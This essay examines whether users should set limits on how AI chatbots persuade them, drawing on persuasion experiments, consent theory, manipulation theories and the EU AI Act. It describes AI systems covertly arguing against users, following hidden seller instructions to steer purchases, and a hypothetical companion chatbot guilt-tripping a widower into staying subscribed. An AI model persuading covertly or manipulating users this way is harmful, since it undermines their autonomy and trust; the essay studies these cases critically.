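# Asking people how they want AI systems to be allowed to change their minds

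## What people would be asked, and what AI persuasion can do

AI chatbots can now change people's opinions on political questions in a few minutes of conversation. This raises the question of which methods of influence they may use, and who should decide. One proposal is to ask the people being persuaded which ways of changing their minds they accept, and to require the systems to follow their answers. Before today's chatbots, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposed this for recommender systems, the software that picks a user's next video or article. The system would ask users whether they were comfortable with an item changing their tastes before showing it to them. The paper compared this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it.

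Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether her city should charge drivers to enter the centre, and she leans against the charge. The chatbot could list figures on traffic, air quality and shop takings from cities that have one. It could argue for the charge. It could give only the strongest objection to her view. It could tell the story of a child with asthma who lives beside a main road. Or, if she wants help with the city's consultation form, it could give her a draft with "support" already ticked, which she is free to change.

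If someone had asked her a month earlier, she might have welcomed the figures and the objection, as long as she had stated her own view first. She might have accepted one-sided argument only on request and rejected the story as a trick. She might have had no opinion about the ticked box, because it had never occurred to her that a form could influence anyone. Another user could disagree with her on most of this, finding lists of figures numbing, thinking the child's story helps him understand what the policy is for, and resenting the box.

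Answers like these express *influence preferences*, which are a person's views on which ways of changing their beliefs, values or choices are acceptable. *Persuasion* means any intentional attempt to change what someone believes, values or does, whether or not the method is acceptable. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word more narrowly, for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Theories of manipulation differ, and the wider sense allows us to call the asthma story an attempt to persuade without first deciding whether it is manipulative. A *nudge* steers choice by changing how options are presented, while leaving every option open. The ticked box is a type of nudge called a default. *Elicitation* is any method of finding out a preference, such as a survey, an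 interview, a settings menu or observing a choice.

Influence preferences are a kind of *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences, including how they may change. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's observation that people endorse some of their preferences and disown others. For example, someone can have a racist instinct and wish not to have it. Ashton and Franklin add that people also care about how their preferences are changed. One of the two dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them. Someone in that position could welcome a cookery course but object to an advertiser secretly causing the same change. Ashton and Franklin therefore think that data on what caused a shift can never be enough to tell whether it was welcome, and that somebody has to find out what the user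 thinks of it.

### Three requests, for oneself or for everyone

A person who sets limits for a chatbot might make very different choices, such as consenting to nudges, asking for counterarguments, or banning emotional appeals.

Consenting to nudges is awkward because many nudges work on people who do not notice them, so consent has to come in advance. General consent also leaves much unclear about which nudges are allowed. For example, someone who agrees to defaults that save energy has not obviously agreed to defaults that favour a sponsor.

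Research on how people talk to chatbots gives one reason to want counterarguments from them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote every reply, with instructions to argue against the participant's starting position. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many participants in pilot studies described an AI's position as hard-coded, so they saw little point in trying to change it. A chatbot that raised objections to its own case might make some of the objections that users don't, although Tomaino's studies concern objections that people make for themselves. A request for counterarguments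 is also ambiguous, because it could mean objections to the chatbot's argument or to the user's own view. For the user who dislikes the driving charge, the first kind would help protect her from being persuaded, while the second would push her towards supporting the charge.

A ban on emotional appeals requires someone to decide what counts as one. A story about a child with asthma appeals to emotion, but it is also a fair example of what dirty air does.

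People can make each request for themselves or for everybody. A user might refuse moving stories for herself but be happy for her neighbour to have them, or enjoy them herself but want them kept from children. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports both kinds of view. Some 18% of respondents to its survey opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence users. Part of this opposition came from people wanting to make their own decisions, and the rest came from concern about bias, which respondents traced to designers, companies, governments or religious bodies. A personal setting addresses the concern about agency fairly well, but it does little for someone who worries that a company is tilting a whole country's opinions. Some respondents attached conditions to their preferences, such as "unless expressly requested", and a few noted that what users want may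 differ from the "greater good".

### How strong the persuasion is

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has spent two years measuring such influence. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) covers dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. The hardest test of AI persuasion came in June 2026, when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. Conversations in the first of these experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with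 an AI about something non-political.

The strong human persuaders included roughly the top tenth of a 1,154-person persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) who chose the issues and were paid to research them, and professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. Cash prizes went up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
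|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It cut their deficit against the AI, measured within each experiment, from 6.0 points to 4.1, though their own gain was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting the stance, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

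The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and its checkable claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

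In the last experiment, participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity raised them by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

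If the sheer number of factual claims moves opinions, a chatbot that obeyed a ban on emotional appeals would keep most of its power over them. The same seems to hold for action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge people to sign real petitions, and the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points in the larger of two experiments. They compared eight strategies, one of which was emotional activation. Giving plain information about the issue did worst but still raised signing by 16.2 points, while the best strategy, a combination of all the others, raised it by 23.7. None of these experiments tested a chatbot under a user's ban, but the results suggest that people who banned emotional appeals and assumed facts were safe would still be open to much of a chatbot's persuasion.

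### Why taking part matters

All these experiments paid people to sit through the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use political science's older distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. A paid experiment guarantees that people receive the message, but outside one they can ignore it, and mostly they do. US campaigns tried AI text messaging in the 2026 midterm elections, sometimes to persuade, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign whose chatbot got a response from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted.

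A persuader might get round this by hiding the persuasion inside people's existing conversations. Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a field experiment with 3,160 participants. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

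This result matters more for the proposal to ask people than the contest with the debaters does. The largest effects require a person to take part, and that person can be asked first and can refuse. Permission could then have real force, because a refusal would withhold the participation the persuader needs. If stealth had worked as well as open argument, a persuader could have skipped asking without losing any influence.

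This result concerns only one policy, and the amount of persuasion depended on how often the subject came up. People who ask for a recommendation are already paying attention to the subject, and many everyday choices may be less firm than views on economic policy. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), participants spent up to ten minutes with a chatbot before choosing between two novels, *Kafka on the Shore* and *Norwegian Wood*. The chatbot had hidden instructions to subtly favour one of them. Participants knew that it served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, but they weren't shown the instructions, and the chatbot still steered their choices.

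Taking part in a conversation also doesn't mean giving permission. The user who asked about the driving charge started the conversation herself, but the system can't tell from her continued typing whether she accepts the story or the ticked box.

### When an answer is reliable

If permission can have force, the quality of the answer matters a good deal. To be reliable, an answer has to stay much the same when the person is asked on another day or in different words. Preferences in general are often unstable. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people partly assemble their preferences when asked for them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are identical, and they express different preferences depending on whether they choose, rate or price the options. Similarly,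 an assistant that uses a default could be described as one that "arranges options to help you reach your goals" or as one that "steers you without giving reasons".

People can give stable answers while misunderstanding what the influence does, so their understanding needs a separate test. Someone who would let an AI persuade her with facts but not with stories probably assumes that she would notice false facts. Participants in the expert-persuader experiments mostly didn't notice them. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

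A person's answer should also match what they choose. Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want, from *revealed preferences*, which are what their choices show they want. A user may ask for counterarguments and then gradually switch to a chatbot that flatters her. Ashton and Franklin point out that people can misreport what they want, but that their behaviour also depends on the options in front of them. The conflict alone therefore doesn't show which preference to trust.

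The last test is whether a user's meta-preferences are independent of the persuader. A system that must respect those meta-preferences can get around them by changing them first and then proceeding with permission. Ashton and Franklin saw this gap in their own proposal and left open how easily a system could exploit it. Kanwal and Tran treat asking people about their preferences as an intervention in how those preferences form, so even an honest question can have some effect of this kind.

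People disagree about how much weight to give these answers, which may fail some of these tests. One view is that each person should set the limits on how AI systems may influence them, and the systems should treat the answers as binding. Defenders of fixed limits reply that some methods should be forbidden even if a user has agreed to them. Others would have the public as a whole decide, through a procedure that produces one set of rules for everyone.

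## The case for letting each person set the limits

The argument for making AI systems follow each user's influence preferences runs like this:

1. People have authority over how others change their minds.
2. The same influence can respect one person and wrong another.
3. Only the person herself can say which it does in her case.
4. So an AI system should ask her which kinds of influence she accepts, and comply with her answer.

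Ashton and Franklin defend a similar view for recommender systems. Most support for the premises comes from philosophers who write about consent and autonomy.

### Authority over one's own mind

Most people already accept that each person has this sort of authority over her own body. A surgeon needs a patient's permission even for an operation that would do her good. Douglas and Forsberg argue in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (2021) that the law should also recognise a right against significant interference with a person's mind without her consent. If a company secretly drugged a woman's water to make her favour the driving charge, its offence would include interfering with her mind, as well as whatever the drug did to her body.

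The obvious objection is that people change each other's minds all the time without permission. A neighbour who mentions a new study of air pollution has wronged nobody. Some defenders of a right over one's own mind accept this and define the right so that argument doesn't violate it. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* describes it as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, which rules out drugging but allows rational argument. In *Protecting Minds*, Thomas Douglas says the right protects against changes caused by processes that are insensitive to the relevant reasons, such as subliminal images and loot boxes, the randomised prizes in computer games. On either account, a chatbot that gives figures about the charge needs no permission, and a user who forbids one-sided argument cannot appeal to this right.

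Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments is at stake, and she may be right about the salt, but it is his dinner and he should have the last word. Enoch calls this kind of autonomy *sovereignty*, and a user can plausibly appeal to it in conversations with her own assistant. A neighbour may talk to her about air pollution in the street, but she can walk away, and he may not follow her indoors to finish. Telling a chatbot to stop arguing is a way of walking away while keeping the tool for other purposes. This gives her a strong claim over her own assistant but almost none over speech in general, and no say in what campaigners print or what the chatbot tells other people.

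### One influence, two people

Consent is the simplest reason why the same act can wrong one person and not another. Enoch describes giving consent as using a *normative power*, the ability to change what others are allowed to do by deciding that they may. He quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who wrote that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party". On Dempsey's account, valid consent creates an "exclusionary permission", which lets the other person disregard certain reasons against the act. Someone who acts on that permission does not wrong the person who gave it. Whether consent is valid depends on what the person giving it knew and how free she was. If a participant in Kalla's field experiment had asked for an assistant that covertly argued with her, the stealth chatbot's replies would have been a service to her.

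People can also differ before anyone has asked them anything, and Frankfurt's theory of desire explains how. Pomona College course notes set out the definitions in his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a first-order desire. Frankfurt cares most about *second-order volitions*, which are desires that a certain first-order desire move one to act. He imagines a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire without the volition. An unwilling addict has the craving and wants it not to move him. When it does, Frankfurt thinks the addict can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him. A willing addict is delighted with his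 craving. Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton, and he includes young children and some adults.

The story of the child with asthma persuades listeners because they respond readily to one vivid case. The user who thinks such stories are tricks regards this tendency in herself as a weakness, much as the unwilling addict regards his craving. The user who finds that the story helps him understand the policy is glad to have the tendency. A chatbot that tells both of them the story therefore exploits her tendency but not his, because he endorses it.

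It is fair to ask why second-order attitudes should have this authority. One objection in the Pomona notes is that a person's upbringing may have brought her desires into harmony. Someone whose parents taught her to distrust feeling may disown her sympathy for the child only because of that teaching. Another objection is that there is no clear reason to stop at the second order when there could be a third or a fourth. Frankfurt later tried to stop the regress by adding a decisive commitment, by which the person settles the matter. Enoch is unsure that this works, but he still thinks that a desire in harmony with a person's other desires is deeper than one she would like to lose. The premise requires no more than that, since it says only that people differ in what they endorse and that the difference matters morally. Higher-order desires do not have to win every conflict, and *Recognising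 the importance of preference change* itself warns that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference.

### Why an outsider cannot settle it

A system may not be able to tell which user welcomes the story by watching what they do. *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect* (Reijula and Hertwig, 2020) describes a man who craves sweets and thinks they are worth the weight gain, and a woman who hardly saves because she cares more about living fully than about living long. A policymaker might conclude that both have weak self-control, but both are acting on settled preferences. To an observer, the man may look the same as a dieter who resolves to skip dessert, eats it and regrets it.

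According to *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that observation alone cannot reveal both what someone wants and how rationally she pursues it, so an observer has to add a normative assumption. A user who opens one angry article after another may like being angry and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want calm and be bad at getting it. Asking her directly can help decide between these explanations, if the observer assumes that people's answers mostly reflect what they want.

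Engineers have looked for methods that don't require asking people. Ashton and Franklin discuss one that penalises a recommender for "unnatural" shifts in taste, meaning those that a random selection of items would not have caused. This would penalise a recommender for helping someone acquire a taste for opera, even if that person wanted to acquire it.

The harder objection is that the person may have nothing to report. The user in the driving-charge example had no opinion about the ticked box, and Kanwal and Tran's review suggests that people often assemble a preference when asked for one. The reply depends on what it means for her to "say" which influence is acceptable. If she is reporting a fact about herself, she may get it wrong, or there may be no fact yet. If she is making a decision, as Enoch does about the salt, an answer she forms on the spot is still her decision. The second reading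 makes the premise much easier to defend, but anyone who adopts it must allow that her decision may serve her badly.

A critic could accept all this and still propose not asking people what limits they want. Many philosophers and economists hold that serving a person means respecting her *idealized preferences*, the ones she would have with full information, no pressure and time to reflect. A system that could estimate those preferences might serve her better by following them than by following her own hasty answer.

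Franklin, Ashton and their co-authors reply that idealized preferences already rest on meta-preferences, because the result depends on the conditions chosen for idealizing. The user who distrusts stories would want calm reflection to count, and calm reflection might give the child with asthma little weight. The other user may feel that he sees a policy clearly only when it moves him. Franklin and colleagues point out that people can locate their true preferences in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. Ranking calm above feeling means ranking some of a person's preferences above others, which is a meta-preference. Whoever does the idealizing must therefore learn that person's meta-preference or substitute his own. He cannot learn it by idealizing, because he would have to choose the conditions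 first.

This argument works well against treating calm and reflection as universal standards, but less well against treating information as one. Suppose the user opposes the charge because she believes ambulances would have to pay it. By almost any standard, she would prefer to know that they are exempt, since the mistake frustrates her own aims. A critic can therefore keep the information requirement without asking anyone. Asking also isn't neutral, because someone has to choose when to ask, and she may answer differently on a quiet morning than after an argument at work. Still, the argument does establish that her own standard has to count somewhere, and asking her is the most direct way to include it.

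### Three kinds of consent to one story

The user told the chatbot not to use moving stories when she set it up. A month later, she asks it about the driving charge. The top of the screen now shows a notice that the chatbot may use "examples and personal stories" and that anyone who continues accepts this. She continues. Suppose also that she cares a lot about how policies affect children and would agree, on reflection, that she should consider the child beside the main road when she decides. May the chatbot tell her the story?

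If *actual consent* is what counts, it may not, because she refused.

The company will claim to have *tacit consent*, which people express through conduct. Enoch's example is a boxer who accepts punches by climbing into the ring, perhaps without saying so. Dougherty (2021) notes in *Consent* that philosophers disagree about whether consent requires only a mental attitude or some outward behaviour as well. The boxer consents on either view, since he means to accept the punches and everyone understands what climbing in means. But the user may not have read the line, and people type to chatbots because they want answers. Her typing counts as tacit consent to the story only if the company gets to decide what it means.

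*Hypothetical consent* is what a person would agree to under conditions that do not hold. Here the answer depends on the conditions, because she would agree if she had reflected on her concern for children but refuse if the chatbot had asked her in her usual frame of mind.

Many philosophers doubt that hypothetical consent matters. They argue that a power nobody exercised changes nothing, just as water that might have been there does not quench thirst. Hypothetical consent also looks redundant. If doctors give a blood transfusion to an unconscious woman who would have agreed to it, her reasons for wanting to live seem to justify the transfusion without any mention of consent. Enoch replies that her reasons could have been almost anything, from fear of death to wanting to finish a philosophy paper, and that the doctors do not need to know which, since it can be enough for them that she would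 have agreed.

He then adds two more unconscious patients, a Christian Scientist whose faith, in his example, forbids transfusions, and someone who is terrified of needles. Both would have refused treatment if awake. Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the frightened patient, and that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling, even if survival would be equally good for both. The frightened patient would happily lose the fear, but the Christian Scientist's faith is part of how she understands herself. He calls the concern behind this judgement *nonalienation*, which is about letting people live by the commitments they identify with.

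Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation when a person cannot speak, but it cannot serve sovereignty, because what she would have chosen under other conditions does not override what she did choose. Enoch applies the point to politics, arguing that a dictatorship that matched all its subjects' deep commitments would still be a dictatorship. Similarly, a chatbot that correctly guessed how each user wanted to be influenced, but never asked, would deny users a decision that belongs to them.

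The user in the example is awake and typing, so the chatbot can ask her what she wants and doesn't have the doctors' excuse for guessing. It must respect her refusal, although it may ask whether she would like to hear about a family on the main road. When little is at stake and she has never expressed a view, the chatbot can act on a guess for the time being. Enoch gives the example of a stranger who gently wakes a sleeping passenger at the last stop.

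### From asking to complying

The main alternative to complying with a person's answer is, roughly, to treat it as one consideration among several. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose AI assistant should aim at the ideal of a good assistant, with the user's preferences informing how it helps rather than serving as the target. Preferences shift through learning, reflection and drift, and people adapt them to circumstances that may be oppressive or addictive. A system that only serves preferences therefore has no principled way to choose between earlier and later ones. The paper adds that a good assistant recognises that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. On that view, the chatbot might be right to tell the story, because the user's concern for children matters more to her than her rule about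 stories.

Franklin and Ashton are two of the paper's four authors, and its view is closer to their earlier proposal than it first appears. The ideal assistant also respects autonomy and avoids manipulation. It doesn't assume it knows for certain what the person values, so it will often have to ask. Where the two views conflict, a defender of compliance can fairly reply that a chatbot that overrides a user's rule because of values it has attributed to her is exerting the influence she refused, and that its owner may have an interest in the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a stronger case when her answers don't cover the situation, or when they conflict, such as when she wanted arguments in January and none in March.

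Following a person's answer is also easier to defend when she refuses an influence, because the system only has to hold back. If she permits one, she removes the complaint that it would wrong her, but the system can still decline for other reasons, such as harm to her neighbours. If she asks for invented statistics to support her side, this argument doesn't require the chatbot to invent them.

### Nudging oneself and asking for an argument

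Consent applies most easily when people design the influence themselves. Reijula and Hertwig call this *self-nudging*, and their model is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In their modern examples, people keep chocolate spread in the fridge so that they have to wait for it to soften, or replace a social media site with a news site as their browser's home page. People can also appoint a colleague to make them wear a rival football team's shirt if they skip the gym. Reijula and Hertwig offer these as illustrations and have not tested them.

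Reijula and Hertwig checked the 14 studies in a meta-analysis of nudges towards fruit and vegetables and found that the experimenters never told participants what they had changed. A person who nudges herself has to know what the arrangement does, because she sets it up, and she decides how hard it will be to undo. Reijula and Hertwig concede that a life full of such devices could become rigid and joyless, but they think failures of self-control cause far more suffering.

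An AI system complicates this a little because it brings back an outside party. A user who tells her chatbot to "help me read better news" lets it choose the method. If she instead tells it to show her one long article before any headlines, and can cancel the instruction whenever she likes, she is much closer to the person with the chocolate spread.

A request for argument is an even clearer case. Suppose the user suspects that she opposes the driving charge mainly because her friends do, and asks the chatbot to make the best case for it and not go easy on her. She has chosen this influence and knows which way it will push her. It works by giving her reasons, so it raises no difficulty even under the narrow rights over one's mind, and she can stop at any point. A rule protecting her from one-sided persuasion here would prevent her from testing her own opinion, which is a sensible thing to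 do.

### A request to hear no disagreement

Suppose she tells the chatbot never to show her anything that disagrees with her, about the charge or any other subject. Refusing an influence is the clearest way to exercise authority over one's own mind. People are free to cancel a newspaper or leave the room when an argument starts, so the chatbot apparently has to comply.

But this protection also influences her. If the chatbot keeps discussing the charge and supplies only material on her side, it will probably strengthen her opinion. It will also withhold information that could lead her to withdraw the instruction. Odysseus chose to be tied up for one stretch of sea and knew what he was avoiding, whereas her instruction has no end date and covers subjects she has not thought of yet.

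A defender of user-set limits can accept only part of the request. The user may forbid counterarguments she did not ask for, but she cannot require the chatbot to pretend that none exist. If she asks whether such charges have hurt shops elsewhere, and the evidence goes against her, the chatbot can reply that a full answer would break her rule and ask whether she wants it. That reply already reveals that there is evidence against her view, so once she asks a direct question, the chatbot can follow the strictest version of her rule only by lying.

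It also matters where the wish came from. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), Enoch treats consent as both extremely important and often suspect, and discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to their circumstances. A user may want the shield because a year of AI sycophancy (agreement or flattery without good reason) has made disagreement feel like an insult. Another may want it because she has left a controlling religious group and knows how its arguments work on her. The two requests can look identical from outside, and the premise that only the person can say applies to both. Enoch's hospital cases do not settle the matter, because he is not sure whether doctors may treat a conscious patient who refuses a transfusion only from fear of needles.

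As a compromise, a user's limits could expire every few months unless she renews them after reading a plain list of the subjects on which the chatbot has held something back. The list would give her a reason to reconsider without the chatbot arguing with her. If she still renews, a defender of this view has to respect her choice and accept that she may end up more certain and less well informed than if the chatbot had ignored her limits.

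## The case for fixed limits and for limits set by the public

Suppose a widower signs up for a companion chatbot, an app that talks to its users as a friend or partner would. During set-up it asks which kinds of influence he accepts, and he ticks "anything that works". Six months later he tries to cancel his subscription. The chatbot tells him it will be alone without him and it had thought he was different from the people who left it. He feels guilty and keeps the subscription.

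If each person sets the limits, the widower has little to complain about because he agreed, but defenders of fixed limits think he still has a complaint. Supporters of public rules point out that persuasion also affects people who never use the chatbot.

### What counts as manipulation

Defenders of fixed limits most want to forbid manipulative methods, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys the main theories. They differ on which of three emotional appeals are manipulative: the story of the child with asthma when it is true, the same story when the chatbot has invented the child, and the guilt that the companion chatbot uses on the widower.

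| Manipulation is ... | True story | Invented story | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| influence that skips reasoning altogether | No | No | No |
| any non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| trickery | Only if it misleads | Yes | Yes, if he has nothing to feel guilty about |
| pressure | No | No | Yes |
| hidden influence | Not if told openly | Yes | Not if he sees what the chatbot is doing |
| indifference to the target's reasons | Depends why the chatbot tells it | Yes | Almost certainly |

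The idea that manipulation *bypasses reason* is modeled on hypnosis and subliminal advertising. Read literally, it covers very few influences. The user who hears about the child thinks about what she has heard, and the widower thinks about whether to leave, so neither counts as manipulated. A looser version covers every influence that isn't rational. That includes the widower's guilt, but it also includes graphic warnings about smoking and appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask people to imagine being treated as they plan to treat others. One could instead treat emotion as part of reason. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we still need to know which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

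*Trickery* theories can answer this. In 1996 Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. The invented child produces a false belief. The widower's guilt doesn't fit his situation, assuming that leaving does the chatbot no harm. The true story meets these ideals if the sympathy it produces fits the facts about dirty air. But the user is still manipulated, even though every statement is true, if the child's asthma has little to do with traffic or if the chatbot tells the story to draw attention away from what the charge would cost low-paid drivers.

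The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in his 2025 book. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, a summary of the book, he objects to influences that guide people without giving them "a fair shot at making deliberate choices". A true story usually leaves the listener that chance. Sunstein doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation, but he thinks an approximate one is good enough for the legal right he proposes against some forms of it.

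Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out nagging, since a teenager who nags for a new phone deceives nobody. Some philosophers therefore also count *pressure* that falls short of coercion as manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, so the patient takes it to stay on good terms. The companion chatbot does much the same to the widower. Nobody is penalized for disagreeing in either version of the child's story, but most defenders of this account say only that *some* manipulation is pressure, so they can still condemn the use of an invented child on other grounds.

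In 2025 Noggle tried to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by causing a mistake. A trick causes a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure causes people to act against their better judgement. The widower makes the second kind of mistake if he knows he should cancel and stays only to relieve his guilt. But pressure may not always work this way, since a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may be choosing sensibly.

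Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as *hidden influence*, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits the ticked box on the consultation form and the invented child, because the user can't see that the chatbot made her up. The widower is the hard case, since he may know exactly what the chatbot is trying to get him to do and how. A defender of the definition can reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip still makes his own decision, only for a bad reason. That reply is consistent, but a fixed limit based on the definition would leave the widower unprotected.

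On Michael Klenk's account, a manipulator is someone who doesn't care whether his method shows the target any reasons. He need not act in secret or intend to mislead. The account suits AI systems because they can pick up methods that nobody chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out many versions of a website and keeps the ones that raise sales or win votes. A chatbot that tells the child's story only because testing showed that it shifts opinions manipulates the user, even if every word is true. It would not be manipulating the user if it told the same story because the child's illness bears on the decision. A regulator could not tell these cases apart by reading the conversation and would have to examine how the company trained and tested the system.

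Only the loosest of these theories rules out all moving stories, and it rules out too much else to be believable. A fixed ban on emotional appeals is therefore hard to defend, although a user may still refuse them for herself. The case against inventing the child, or against making a lonely man feel guilty for leaving, is much stronger. Rule-makers don't have to wait for philosophers to agree. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics it is often enough to identify the feature of an influence that bothers people and ask whether it is a problem. A rule could forbid chatbots to invent witnesses, or to claim that they suffer when users leave, without defining manipulation.

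Even a complete ban on manipulation would not replace personal limits, because someone who keeps offering good arguments after being asked to stop is overstepping without manipulating anyone. The user who wants her chatbot to stop arguing about the driving charge would still need a setting for that.

### Whether anyone can consent to it

Medical ethicists widely agree that consent is invalid if it is obtained by manipulation, as when a surgeon manipulates a patient into agreeing to an operation. The widower's case is different because nobody manipulated him into ticking the box. He gave permission for manipulation that came later.

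Sometimes this kind of permission clearly works. Theatre audiences expect a play to work on their feelings, and card players expect bluffs. Sarah Buss argues that people who value their autonomy need not reject manipulation in general, since courtship often involves it and may even require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, until someone manipulates her into sticking to her decision. If she had asked a friend beforehand to do whatever it took, it would be hard to say the friend wronged her.

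How far consent can justify manipulation depends on why manipulation is wrong. Sophie Gibert thinks it is wrong only when it infringes some other right, and people can waive many of their rights. Massimo Renzo thinks that a manipulator takes over a person's ability to make decisions and uses it for his own ends. Permission seems to answer this objection when the person has set the end herself, such as staying away from her partner, but less so when the end is a company's wish to keep a subscriber. Noggle thinks manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, and a mistake is still a mistake when the person has authorised it. But people can have good reasons to accept a mistake. For example, a runner might ask her coach to lie about how far she has left to go.

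The claim that nobody can consent to manipulation is therefore too strong. The widower's case suggests a better argument for fixed limits. He agreed to methods that he could not foresee, and the guilt that stops him cancelling will probably also stop him withdrawing his permission. The runner's coach, by contrast, tells one lie for one purpose, and the arrangement ends with the race. A rule could allow that arrangement without letting a company excuse its methods because a user agreed to "anything that works".

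Such a limit is fixed in the sense that it applies however the target answers, but it can still have other exceptions. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, and most would allow an interrogator to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where he has hidden a bomb.

### What EU law forbids

The European Union has written a fixed limit into Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

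1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

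The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices explain how it interprets the law, but they are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the law is interpreted, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

The list of techniques draws on several of the philosophical theories. It includes influence that people can't perceive and influence that they notice but can't resist, so the widower's awareness would not excuse the chatbot. Manipulation can count even if nobody intended it, because a system can learn it in training. The distortion has to go beyond what the European Commission calls "lawful persuasion", and authorities normally judge it by the likely effect on an average member of the group the system targets.

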